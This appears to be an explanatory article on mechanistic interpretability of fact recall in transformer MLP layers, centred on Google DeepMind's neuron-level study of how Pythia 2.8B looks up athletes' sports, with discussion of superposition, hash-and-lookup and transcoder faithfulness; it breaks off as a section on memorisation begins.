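# Whether Fact Lookup in Transformer MLPs Decomposes into Sparse Entity-to-Attribute Features

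## What it would mean for fact lookup to be sparse and readable

Large language models can state many facts without consulting a document. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a capable model continues with "basketball", so its weights must hold some link between the name and the sport. Fact lookup is the computation that turns the pieces of an entity's name into an internal representation of the entity's attributes, such as a sport, a team or a country. Much of it takes place in the model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. How these layers store facts remains unsettled. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, called it "still unclear" and constructed fact-storing MLPs instead of probing trained models.

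There are two competing accounts of what the MLP layers do with a name. On the distributed account, many neurons in several layers each make a small contribution, and nothing between the name and the finished result has a meaning a person could put into words. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, came close to this view after studying how one model looks up athletes' sports. On the sparse account, the name "Michael Jordan" activates a unit that stands for him, that unit activates another that stands for basketball, and little else matters. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the simplest version of this idea, in which one large weight between a "Golden Gate Bridge" unit and an "in San Francisco" unit is enough to store where the bridge is.

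The evidence for short paths of this kind comes mostly from transcoders, which are sparse learned copies of MLP layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a version of them to graph a model's computation. The distributed and sparse accounts could both be right, because the first describes the model's own neurons and the second relies on units in a copy. It is much harder to establish that the paths exist in the model than to find them in the copy.

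### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Michael" and "Jordan" are two tokens. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If $x^{\ell-1}$ is the vector at one position before layer $\ell$, then

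$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell},$$

where $a^{\ell}$ is the output of attention and $m^{\ell}$ the output of the MLP layer. Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP layer processes each position separately, so it can combine "Michael" with "Jordan" only after attention has copied "Michael" to the "Jordan" position.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the space of these vectors. The dot product of a vector with the direction for "first name is Michael" measures how strongly the vector carries that feature.

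Leaving out normalisation, the MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the vector to a wider hidden layer, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each hidden entry separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the original width. Each hidden entry is a neuron. Write $k_i$ for the row of $W_{\text{in}}$ that feeds neuron $i$, $b_i$ for its bias, and $v_i$ for the column of $W_{\text{out}}$ that leaves it. The same formula then becomes a sum over neurons:

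$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_i h_i\,v_i, \qquad h_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Each neuron adds a fixed output vector $v_i$, scaled by its activation $h_i$, to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the usual terms, calling $k_i$ a key that the input may match and $v_i$ the value that a match retrieves. If $u$ is the basketball direction, neuron $i$ contributes $h_i\,(u \cdot v_i)$ to the layer's output along $u$, and that output is exactly the sum of these contributions plus a constant.

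The sum has many terms. According to *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, each MLP layer has just under 50,000 neurons, and the 96 MLP layers together hold about 116 billion of the model's 175 billion parameters.

### One neuron as an AND gate

A single neuron can store a fact about Michael Jordan. Suppose that `is_michael` and `is_jordan` are the dot products of the incoming vector with the two name directions, each 1 if the name is present and 0 if not. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind writes the simplest neuron that detects the full name as

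$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is\_michael} + \text{is\_jordan} - 1),$$

where ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. (Many models use GELU, a smoother function of much the same shape.)

| Name | is_michael | is_jordan | Sum minus 1 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
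| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron is active only when both names are present, so it acts as a logical AND. If its output vector $v_i$ points along the basketball direction, the layer adds "basketball" to the vector for Michael Jordan and nothing to the others. Sanderson and Sun point out that the same output vector can also include the Chicago Bulls and the number 23, so one neuron could supply everything the model has stored about him.

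The nonlinearity does the essential work here. For any linear function $f$ of the two name directions,

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan}),$$

because both sides add up the same four name parts. A linear layer that pushed the two real basketball players towards basketball would give the same total push to the two invented people.

### Superposition

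Giving every entity its own neuron would make fact lookup easy to read but would waste neurons. Sanderson and Sun note that in practice individual neurons very rarely represent one clean feature. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting features share them.

The geometry allows for this. A space of $n$ dimensions holds at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Sanderson and Sun report a viewer's estimate that 12,288 dimensions have room for well over 40 billion directions if angles of 85 degrees are acceptable. A trained model may use far less of this capacity. Directions that are not quite perpendicular also interfere with each other slightly.

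Sharing changes what a neuron means. Take a neuron that serves both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is\_michael} + \text{is\_tim} + \text{is\_jordan} + \text{is\_duncan} - 1).$$

The neuron's value is 1 for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but it is also 1 for Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan. If it stores facts about each player, it must add Duncan's facts whenever Jordan's name appears. The DeepMind team describes how a layer could still give the right answer. Suppose ten neurons respond to Michael Jordan, each shared with a different second athlete, and each adds 0.1 of basketball plus 0.1 of some fact that belongs only to that second athlete. Basketball then totals 1.0 while each stray fact stays at 0.1, so the layer recalls the right sport even though no neuron in the group represents Michael Jordan alone and the fact can't be read from any one of them. The team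 proposes this as a hypothesis to test, and real layers may work differently.

### The three-step picture of recall

The MLP layers perform only some of the steps between prompt and answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) outlined these steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) and about 1,200 queries per model, all of which the model answered correctly. Later studies started from this outline and tested it.

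In their account, the model combines the tokens of the name at the last one, the only position in the name that can draw on all of them. Early MLP layers then add many attributes of the person to the vector at that position, whether or not they are needed to complete the prompt. Meanwhile, the relation, here "plays the sport of", reaches the final position of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, use the relation to pick the matching attribute out of the name's vector and carry it to the output.

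The evidence for enrichment is the most relevant to MLPs. Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the name's last token into a ranking of the model's vocabulary, took the top 50 tokens, and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. That share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". They then set the MLP outputs at the name's last token to zero across ten consecutive layers. In GPT-2, doing this in the early layers cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs instead cut it by less than 30%.

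For the last step, they blocked attention from the final position to the name. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention layer made an update to the final position with the model's answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers.

In 30.2% of the cases where GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, an attention head's own weights already linked a token of the name to the attribute, so MLP layers are not the only store of facts. The vocabulary ranking is an approximation, and Geva and colleagues acknowledge that it is weakest in early layers, where they place most of the enrichment.

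The evidence for lookup in MLPs also varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated and extended the tests on 17 models. Early MLP layers mattered most in the GPT models and in most of the LLaMA models. In models based on Qwen, early attention appeared to matter more, but the strength of that finding depends on the intervention. When Choe and colleagues corrupted the most influential MLP layers of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the measured effect fell by 84%, compared with 8% for the corresponding attention layers. Attention's contribution showed only when they blocked it outright over five layers at a time. They attributed the difference to attention's ability to pass the same information along other routes. The case for studying lookup in MLPs is therefore good for GPT-style models but weaker for Qwen.

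None of these experiments can decide between the distributed and sparse accounts, because removing ten MLP layers destroys the attributes whether the fact was stored in one dedicated neuron or in ten thousand shared ones. Even location is only a loose guide, since Hase and colleagues found that editing weights outside the layers that causal tracing picks out can change a stored fact (summarised in Kowshik and Feucht, 2024, *Factual Association*).

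### Three tests

To compare the accounts, it helps to break "sparse and readable" into questions that can have different answers.

The lookup of a fact is sparse if only a few units account for it. To measure this with the neuron sum, we can rank neurons by their contribution to the basketball direction and count how many it takes to reach most of the total. For the AND-gate neuron the count is one, so the lookup is sparse. If a thousand neurons each contribute a thousandth, the output is the same but the lookup is not sparse. The result depends on the choice of unit, because a feature in superposition can be one direction in the hidden layer and still involve a large share of the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe interpretable features as typically combinations of "extremely many neurons", each with its own nonlinearity.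 A lookup that is not sparse in neurons may therefore still be sparse in other units.

A layer is readable if we can state what each unit means, including which inputs activate it and what it adds to the residual stream. "Active on Michael Jordan, adds basketball" qualifies if it holds across ordinary text and not only on the prompt under study. A neuron that responds to two hundred unrelated athletes has no description much shorter than the list of their names. It can still be one of only a few neurons active on any one of those names, so a layer can be sparse without being readable.

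A description of an MLP layer is mechanistically faithful if the original layer computes the fact in the way the description claims. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, so you can't tell from the list which one ran. He distinguishes describing what a model represents from describing how it computes. Features that make a vector easier to understand are useful even if the model never uses them as units. A claim about computation has to meet a stricter standard, because it can be clear and match the layer's output on every example tested but still be wrong about how the layer produced that output.

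We can show how with the two kinds of name neuron already introduced. Suppose the original layer contains only the shared neuron, whose output vector adds basketball. The copy contains two AND-gate neurons, one for Michael Jordan and one for Tim Duncan, and each also adds basketball. The layers add the following amounts of basketball.

| Name | Original (one shared neuron) | Copy (one neuron per player) |
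|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 | 0 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 0 |

The copy makes no errors on the three real athletes. It uses one active unit per player, and each unit has an obvious meaning, so it counts as sparse and readable. But it still misdescribes the original, which has no unit for Michael Jordan. Testing more real athletes would not necessarily expose the difference, because the two layers disagree only on names that don't belong to anyone famous. The error would matter to anyone who relied on the copy to change the model. Deleting the copy's Michael Jordan neuron removes his fact and leaves Tim Duncan's in place, but the only neuron available to delete in the original stores both facts.

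Training does not automatically prevent this. The usual objective for a transcoder rewards it for matching the original layer's output and penalises it for having many active units. Neither term measures whether the transcoder uses the same mechanism as the layer, and the sparsity penalty can favour a separate unit for a common input over the shared units that the model uses. Olah built a small example in which a transcoder makes this error. Evidence about faithfulness therefore has to come from inputs unlike the training data, from the weights themselves, or from interventions that change one part of the model and check whether the rest responds as the transcoder predicts. Ameisen and colleagues rely mainly on interventions, and they warn that their replacement for the model's MLP layers "may use different mechanisms from the underlying model".

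## How Pythia 2.8B looks up an athlete's sport, neuron by neuron

On 23 December 2023, four researchers at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah, published a five-part study of how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. Pythia 2.8B is an open language model from the research group EleutherAI with 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The researchers wanted to explain, from the weights of individual neurons, how the MLP layers get from a name to a sport, but concluded that they had fallen short. They did narrow the lookup down to five MLP layers, and they tested and rejected the strong forms of two hypotheses about those layers.

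### Choosing the athletes

Sports suited the study because each answer, such as "basketball", has many examples. The model must also combine tokens to recognize people's names. "Adam Smith", "Adam Driver" and "Will Smith" share first or last names but refer to three unrelated people, so one part of such a name is rarely enough to determine the person's attributes.

The Google DeepMind team started from several thousand athletes listed in Wikidata and kept those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. That left 1,500 players of baseball, basketball and American football. Selecting for correct answers lets in some lucky guesses. If the model had stored nothing about 1,000 athletes and picked one of the three sports at random, it would be right about 333 times, and all 333 would count as known facts. The 50% threshold reduces this problem, because a model that spreads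 its probability evenly over three sports gives each only about 33%.

Every prompt began with the same completed example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by the line about the athlete. Without an example, the model put a lot of probability on "his" or "her" as the next word. The team used golf to avoid favouring any of the three sports under study. They chose Pythia 2.8B because it was the smallest model that could do the task for many athletes.

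### Cutting the circuit down to five MLP layers

The researchers worked backwards from the answer. They ran the model on a prompt about a basketball player, such as Tim Duncan, and replaced one component's output at the final position with its output on a prompt about the baseball player George Brett. They did this only along the direct route from that component to the model's output scores, so the fall in the score for basketball relative to baseball measures the component's direct effect on the answer.

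Only a few components had much direct effect. The most important attention heads attended mostly to the last token of the athlete's name, which means that the sport was already present there. Head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20, counting layers from 0) mattered most, and the next five heads got much of their effect from reading its output. The team therefore replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a probe, a linear classifier that takes the vector at the last name token and returns a score for each sport. They computed the probe from the weights of L16H20 and the model's output weights for the three sport words, without any training. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%, and part of that loss came from long names that the model seems to recognise before their last token.

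The same probe, applied to earlier layers, was right about 90% of the time by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 still contributed strongly to the input of L16H20. The team thinks these later layers amplify a sport that earlier layers have already looked up. The cutoff at layer 6 is partly a matter of convenience, since the circuit's accuracy rose fairly continuously as the team included more layers, with diminishing returns from about layer 5.

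Three further simplifications removed most of what remained:

- The team gave the model only the athlete's name, without the example or the word "sport", and the probe still read the sport fairly accurately. The early layers look up the sport whether or not the prompt calls for it.
- They replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages, at little cost. Attention in layers 0 and 1 had already brought the name's tokens together, and removing either of those two layers was catastrophic.
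- They replaced MLP layer 1 with its average output and, for names of exactly two tokens, fixed the attention patterns. The input to MLP layer 2 then became a plain sum of one vector for the first name, one for the surname and a constant.

The first name and the surname occupy different subspaces in that sum, so "Duncan" is represented differently as a first name than as a surname.

| Version of the circuit | Accuracy |
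|---|---|
| Full model, on the selected athletes | 100% |
| Probe replaces everything from layer 16 | 98% |
| Probe applied at layer 6 | about 90% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2, probe at layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, with MLP layer 1 averaged out | 81% |
| Two-token names only, name vectors simply added | 86% |

The last row covers an easier set of names, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. It describes what the researchers call the effective model, in which MLP layers 2 to 6 process the sum of two name vectors and a linear probe reads out one of three sports. Those five layers contain about 50,000 neurons. Random guessing would score 33%, so the effective model keeps most of the lookup and removes nearly everything else. This reduction is probably the study's firmest result, and the rest of the study is an attempt to explain what happens inside the five layers.

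The independence from context is only a tendency. Nanda and colleagues tested it on ordinary text by comparing the model's vectors for the same token with its full context and with at most nine preceding tokens. The two vectors were similar in the early layers, but even at layer 0 their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) was often below 0.95. Early layers mostly process nearby words, with some influence from further back.

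### Groups of neurons that detect compound words

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had already found evidence, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, that early layers combine tokens by using many neurons at once. They trained probes on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use at most $k$ neurons to detect a given feature. If a probe works well with $k=1$, the model may have a dedicated neuron for that feature, but if it works well only with a larger $k$, the information is spread across a group of neurons.

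In the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that groups of neurons represented compound words such as "social security". Each neuron in a group also responded to many unrelated phrases, but these differed from neuron to neuron, so several neurons together can identify the compound. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single broad feature, such as whether a text is Python code. From the sizes of the weights and biases, they estimated that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. In a 32-layer model, that quarter includes layers 2 to 6.

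A probe can show that a group of neurons carries the information "this is the phrase social security", but not how those neurons computed it or which later components use it. The athlete study tried to explain both for the same kind of token combination.

### Single-step detokenization

Detokenization means combining several tokens into a representation of the one thing they name. The simplest way to do it with shared neurons is the scheme introduced earlier, in which ten neurons respond to Michael Jordan and each also responds to a different second athlete. Google DeepMind turned that scheme into a hypothesis about the real model, in which each neuron computes an AND on the name tokens for its own set of athletes and then adds every stored fact about them to the residual stream. Under this hypothesis, there is no intermediate result between name and facts, so one MLP layer could do the whole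 job, even though the model uses five.

The team stated this hypothesis strongly so that its predictions could fail. One prediction is that layers 2 to 6 work in parallel. If every important neuron depends only on the name, then MLP layer 5 does not need anything MLP layer 2 produced. To test this, they took each pair of layers and replaced what the later one received from the earlier one with an average, while leaving the earlier layer's other effects in place. Performance dropped significantly, above all for routes that start at MLP layer 2. Measures that respond to small changes, such as the loss, moved more than accuracy did, as expected when many parts each contribute a little to the same output.

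This result is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. MLP layer 2 might always double the surname vector, whoever the athlete is, and later layers might have adapted to the doubled version. Cutting the connection would then do damage even though layer 2 had looked up nothing. Google DeepMind raised this possibility and relied more on two other tests.

#### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

If certain neurons recognise the name "Michael Jordan" and add everything stored about him, the same neurons should matter for every fact about him. Google DeepMind's third post lists nine facts about Jordan that the model could complete: his sport, the state where he went to college, the year the NBA (the US professional basketball league) drafted him, his team in Chicago, the Charlotte team he owned, the film *Space Jam*, his league, the year he played at the Olympics, and his number, 23.

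They then went through the neurons in MLP layers 2 to 6 one at a time, replacing each neuron's activation at the "Jordan" token with its average over all the athletes and recording the change in the log probability of each correct answer. This gives each fact a list of effects, one per neuron. If the hypothesis is true, any two lists should be highly correlated.

The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the draft year (1984) and the Olympic year (1992), perhaps because both answers are years. A correlation coefficient can hide structure, for instance if two facts share a few important neurons but thousands of irrelevant ones add noise, so the team also looked at scatter plots. The plots showed no relation either. Replacing each neuron's activation with its value for other athletes, instead of with the average, gave similar results.

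The evidence comes only from Jordan, who is very famous, and the effects of changing a single neuron are harder to interpret because a network can sometimes compensate. Even so, the evidence is difficult to reconcile with the hypothesis that detokenization neurons supply all of Jordan's facts together. A weaker version could still be true, in which each neuron adds only some of them.

#### Non-linear excess

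The remaining test asks whether the neurons that pass the sport on to L16H20 compute the AND themselves or receive it from earlier neurons. Google DeepMind used a quantity called the non-linear excess. Let $A$ mean that the first name is Michael and $B$ that the surname is Jordan, and let $E$ be the average of some quantity over the names that fit a description. Then

$$\text{excess} = E(A \wedge B) - E(\neg A \wedge B) - E(A \wedge \neg B) + E(\neg A \wedge \neg B).$$

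The formula measures how much more the full name produces than its two halves do when added together. If the quantity is a sum of one term for the first name and one for the surname, the terms cancel and the result is zero. A perfect AND gives $1-0-0+0=1$, and an OR gives $1-1-1+0=-1$.

It helps to measure each neuron's excess both before and after its nonlinear function (GELU in Pythia, ReLU in this example for simplicity). For example, two neurons might both be active on Michael Jordan and inactive on the other names. One is the AND gate $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is\_michael}+\text{is\_jordan}-1)$. The other is an amplifier whose input comes from an earlier neuron that has already computed the AND.

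| Name | AND gate, before | AND gate, after | Amplifier, before | Amplifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Smith | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Smith | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Excess** | **0** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

The two neurons have identical outputs, but the excess rises from 0 to 1 inside the AND gate and doesn't change inside the amplifier. The rise therefore measures how much of the AND a neuron itself computed.

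For the real model the team took about 100 first names and 100 surnames from the athletes with two-token names and ran every combination. For any one athlete this gives a single name with both parts, about 100 names with each part alone, and about 10,000 with neither. They multiplied each neuron's rise by its direct effect on L16H20, calculated from the weights, and added up the results. If $r_i$ is the rise for neuron $i$ and $d_i$ its direct effect, the share of the lookup that fits the hypothesis is

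$$\frac{\sum_i d_i\, r_i}{\text{total excess in the probe's sport score}}.$$

Under single-step detokenization, this ratio should be close to 1, because the same neurons compute the AND and deliver the fact. The median over athletes was about 0.23, so most of the non-linear part of the answer reaches L16H20 through neurons whose input already depended on the whole name.

The procedure required some judgement. The team counted only neurons whose excess rose, and treated a negative excess before the GELU as zero. Otherwise, a neuron with a negative excess before the GELU and near-zero output on every name would appear to have computed something. GELU also dips slightly below zero for some negative inputs, and a model might use the dip to build an AND that this rule misses. Attempts to allow for that did not bring the ratio close to 1. The researchers said they generally distrust experiments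 built on a difference of differences of differences, but that the result seemed robust to their choices. The conclusion that the ratio is well below 1 is more reliable than the exact figure of 23%, and it also agrees with the damage from cutting connections between layers.

### Hash and lookup

If the layers build on each other, they must produce an intermediate representation between the name and the sport. The team's other hypothesis, hash and lookup, is a simple account of what that might be. In computing, a hash function turns each input into a code that looks random, so similar inputs get unrelated codes. The hypothesis is that the early MLP layers do this to names. "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" share a first name, but the early layers would give them almost perpendicular codes. Later layers would then look up each code and add the right attributes.

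The lookup would hold all the stored knowledge. Hashing only has to scramble its input, so it should work just as well on names of people who don't exist, and even an untrained MLP should do it fairly well. Separate facts can have separate lookup neurons, such as one for basketball players and another for people who played for a team in Chicago. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the low correlations for Michael Jordan's nine facts.

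#### Why one neuron cannot separate the four names

Google DeepMind motivated hashing with an argument about a single neuron that takes the summed name vectors as its input. Write $m$ and $t$ for the vectors that the first names Michael and Tim add, and $j$ and $d$ for those of the surnames Jordan and Duncan. Let a neuron have input weights $k$ and let it fire when $k \cdot x > \theta$. Suppose that it fires on both of the real basketball players:

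$$k\cdot(m+j) > \theta, \qquad k\cdot(t+d) > \theta.$$

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

$$k\cdot(m+d) + k\cdot(t+j) > 2\theta.$$

If two numbers add up to more than $2\theta$, at least one of them is larger than $\theta$. So whatever its weights, the neuron must also fire on Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

Giving each whole name its own code solves the problem. If the codes of the four names are perpendicular and of length 1, a neuron can use the sum of the codes for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as its input weights. It then receives 1 for each of those two names and 0 for the invented ones, so any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the real names from the invented ones.

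The proof covers one neuron, and a whole layer can avoid its conclusion without any hashing. The layer described earlier, with one AND gate per player, adds basketball for the two real players but not for the invented ones. Each gate fires for only one of the real players, so the proof doesn't apply to either gate. The layer applies a threshold to each term before summing them, so the regrouping can change the total.

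Shared neurons can avoid this problem in the same way, but with some noise. In the scheme with ten neurons for Michael Jordan, the name Tim Jordan activates only the one that Michael Jordan shares with Tim Duncan. The other nine require a first name other than Tim. The basketball output is therefore 0.1 for Tim Jordan, an invented player, and 1.0 for Michael Jordan. The four-names argument gives a reason hashing could be useful to a model, but it doesn't prove that a model has to hash.

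#### The evidence on hashing

No layer marks a boundary between scrambling names and looking up sports. Google DeepMind trained a probe after each layer to detect an athlete's sport, using 80% of the names for training and the rest for testing, over ten random splits. If the early layers only scrambled names, the probe would do no better than chance on new athletes until the lookup started, then improve sharply. Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly. It was already about 50% on the summed name vectors, before any of the five layers had acted, where chance is 33%. Some tokens occur in the name of only one famous athlete, so they indicate a sport on their own. Accuracy did jump clearly between layers 4 and 5, which suggests some specialisation.

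Pure hashing should also treat real and invented names alike. The team paired every one-token first name in the data with every one-token surname, separated the known athletes from the rest, and compared the size of the MLP outputs. Known names gave larger outputs as early as MLP layer 1, which is outside the effective model. Some of the "unknown" pairs must belong to real people, although spot checks suggested that this made little difference. Nanda and colleagues consider the larger outputs weak evidence against pure hashing, since a hashing layer might have a more efficient routine for common names.

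The positive evidence comes from the four names. A linear layer, as shown earlier, would give the two real players and the two invented ones the same total output, and so the same midpoint. The team measured the distance between the two midpoints and divided it by the distance obtained when arbitrary unknown names take the place of the swapped ones:

$$\frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(A)+\mathrm{MLP}(B)-\mathrm{MLP}(C)-\mathrm{MLP}(D)\rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(A)+\mathrm{MLP}(B)-\mathrm{MLP}(C')-\mathrm{MLP}(D')\rVert}.$$

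Here $A$ and $B$ are the real athletes, $C$ and $D$ are the same names with the surnames swapped, and $C'$ and $D'$ are the arbitrary names. A ratio of 0 means the layer fully preserves the additive structure, while a ratio near 1 means the swapped names are no closer to the originals than the arbitrary names are.

The ratio was 60 to 70% for most of the layers and slightly lower for MLP layer 2. Some departure from 0 is inevitable because an MLP is nonlinear, so the team compared these layers with ones whose weights and biases it had shuffled at random. The shuffled layers reached only 20 to 40%, so training has made the layers better at breaking up the sum of first name and surname. Starting from unknown names gave about the same result as starting from athletes, as expected if the layers are hashing. The ratio was smaller in the residual stream, which also retains the original name vectors,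 and rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

The strong form of hash and lookup is false on this evidence. The early layers don't scramble names without regard to who they belong to, and the layers don't divide cleanly into hashing and lookup. Google DeepMind had expected this, because further training would push a hashing layer to favour the names that occur in the data. A partial version remains plausible, in which the layers mostly hash and look up, but the early ones already carry some information about the sport and the later ones reinforce it. The researchers say that their evidence broadly supports this version, but that it is extremely hard to falsify. MLP layers 2 to 6 are "hash-like" in that they break additive structure more than shuffled layers do, but nobody has shown in this model that later neurons work by matching a scrambled code for each name.

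### The baseball neuron

One of the roughly 50,000 neurons, neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045), is partly interpretable because it tends to be more active on baseball players than on other athletes. Its AUC is 89.3%, which means that in a random pair of one baseball player and one other athlete, the neuron is more active on the baseball player 89.3% of the time.

The neuron also affects the answer by raising the score for baseball and lowering the score for football through L16H20. When Google DeepMind replaced the neuron's activation with its average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so these values correspond to typical probabilities of about 85%, 75% and 57%. That is a large effect for one neuron, but the model still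 puts more than half of its probability on the right word, so many other neurons must contribute as well.

This neuron is partly an amplifier that detects "plays baseball" after earlier layers have computed it and writes the same thing back more strongly. Its input weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456 with its output weights, and of about 0.2 with the directions that raise baseball through L16H20. If the neuron only amplified, removing those directions from its input weights should have left it unable to identify baseball players, but the AUC only fell from 88.7% to 83%. The neuron therefore also responds to something else that distinguishes baseball players, which could be the stored identities of individual players or an earlier representation of baseball that points in some other direction.

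The researchers tried to separate these possibilities. They took each athlete's vector, removed everything that could be built from the vectors of about 1,500 other athletes, and gave the remainder to the neuron. Its AUC was still about 60%, where chance is 50%, which seemed to show that it used information specific to each person. They later withdrew this conclusion because an amplifier could also score above 50%. If every baseball player's vector is a common "baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise, the other players' vectors capture that direction only imperfectly, so some of it stays in the remainder for the neuron to amplify.

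The label "baseball neuron" also holds only for athletes' names. On news articles, the neuron was active in contexts related to baseball and, to a lesser extent, some other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it was active on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The team didn't study this in detail, but the neuron is probably not monosemantic, meaning it responds to more than one feature. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post offered a partial explanation for "goal", which is that the neuron suppresses American football and goalkeeping is part of soccer.

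### Follow-up work and the authors' own limits

Researchers at Anthropic, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2024, used a learned dictionary of features to study the same kind of prompt. The feature that contributed most to the answer for Babe Ruth fired on text about baseball, and the one for Serena Williams fired on text about tennis. Features that respond to the ends of full names mattered for Jordan and Ruth but not for Williams. The researchers suspected that the model had linked tennis to "Serena" alone, so they tested what happened when several athletes were given the surname Smith. The behaviour of one of the name-ending features matched exactly which athletes kept their sport under the new surname. The model may therefore not need an AND for some athletes, although a dictionary of this kind shows what a model represents and not how its neurons compute it.

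*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-tested three published circuits, including the athlete circuit, and found that a circuit's measured quality depends heavily on how researchers disable the rest of the model. For example, they can replace an activation with an average or with its value on another prompt, and they can do so for whole components or only for particular connections. No two of the seven earlier studies it compared had made all of these choices the same way. The percentages for the reduced athlete circuit are therefore best read as results for one particular way of isolating it. The paper's open-source code, auto_circuit, includes a version of the circuit, called *sports players official*, for a Pythia 2.8B model trained on deduplicated text.

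Little other work has built directly on the neuron-level analysis. In a later review of the project, Nanda wrote that he had seen only a few scattered examples of work that continued it. He called the results "fairly negative" and named transcoders as one alternative worth pursuing.

Nanda and colleagues stopped after the equivalent of six or seven person-months of full-time work. They recommend treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table that produces a "multi-token embedding", a vector for the whole name, and studying what that vector contains. Later layers can read attributes from it. They suspect that the lookup of memorised facts has no readable intermediate steps, but they don't claim to have ruled them out. Their two hypotheses came from one researcher's intuitions, and many alternatives are possible. They also studied only one model and one simple kind of fact, and expect that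 recall involving several steps or a richer structure may work differently.

The study used only 1,500 facts to investigate about 50,000 neurons, which the researchers acknowledge left the analysis badly under-determined. They believe that even Pythia 2.8B stores more than 50,000 facts. A neuron that appears to do nothing useful for these athletes could be essential for facts about cities or films, and a pattern of activity that seems meaningless could make sense alongside untested facts.

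The team also hadn't tried sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. They thought it fairly likely that the model has an "is Michael Jordan" feature somewhere between the name and the sport, and that an extremely wide autoencoder might find it. They didn't expect finding it to explain the lookup. If a feature is spread over many neurons, a researcher in principle has to understand every neuron in the layer to know how the MLP turned one feature into another.

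## Why a memorised table may have no readable intermediate steps

After failing to explain the five MLP layers of Pythia 2.8B, Google DeepMind researchers asked in the study's fourth post whether the kind of explanation they wanted could exist. They argue that looking up a fact is mostly memorisation, and that when a network looks up an answer in a memorised table, there are no meaningful intermediate steps to compute. If they are right, the lack of readable structure comes from the task itself, and better tools would not have changed the result.

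### Microfeatures and macrofeatures

In a pure memorisation task, earlier examples don't help with a new one, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help predict which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. In a generalisation task, earlier examples reveal rules that also apply to new ones.

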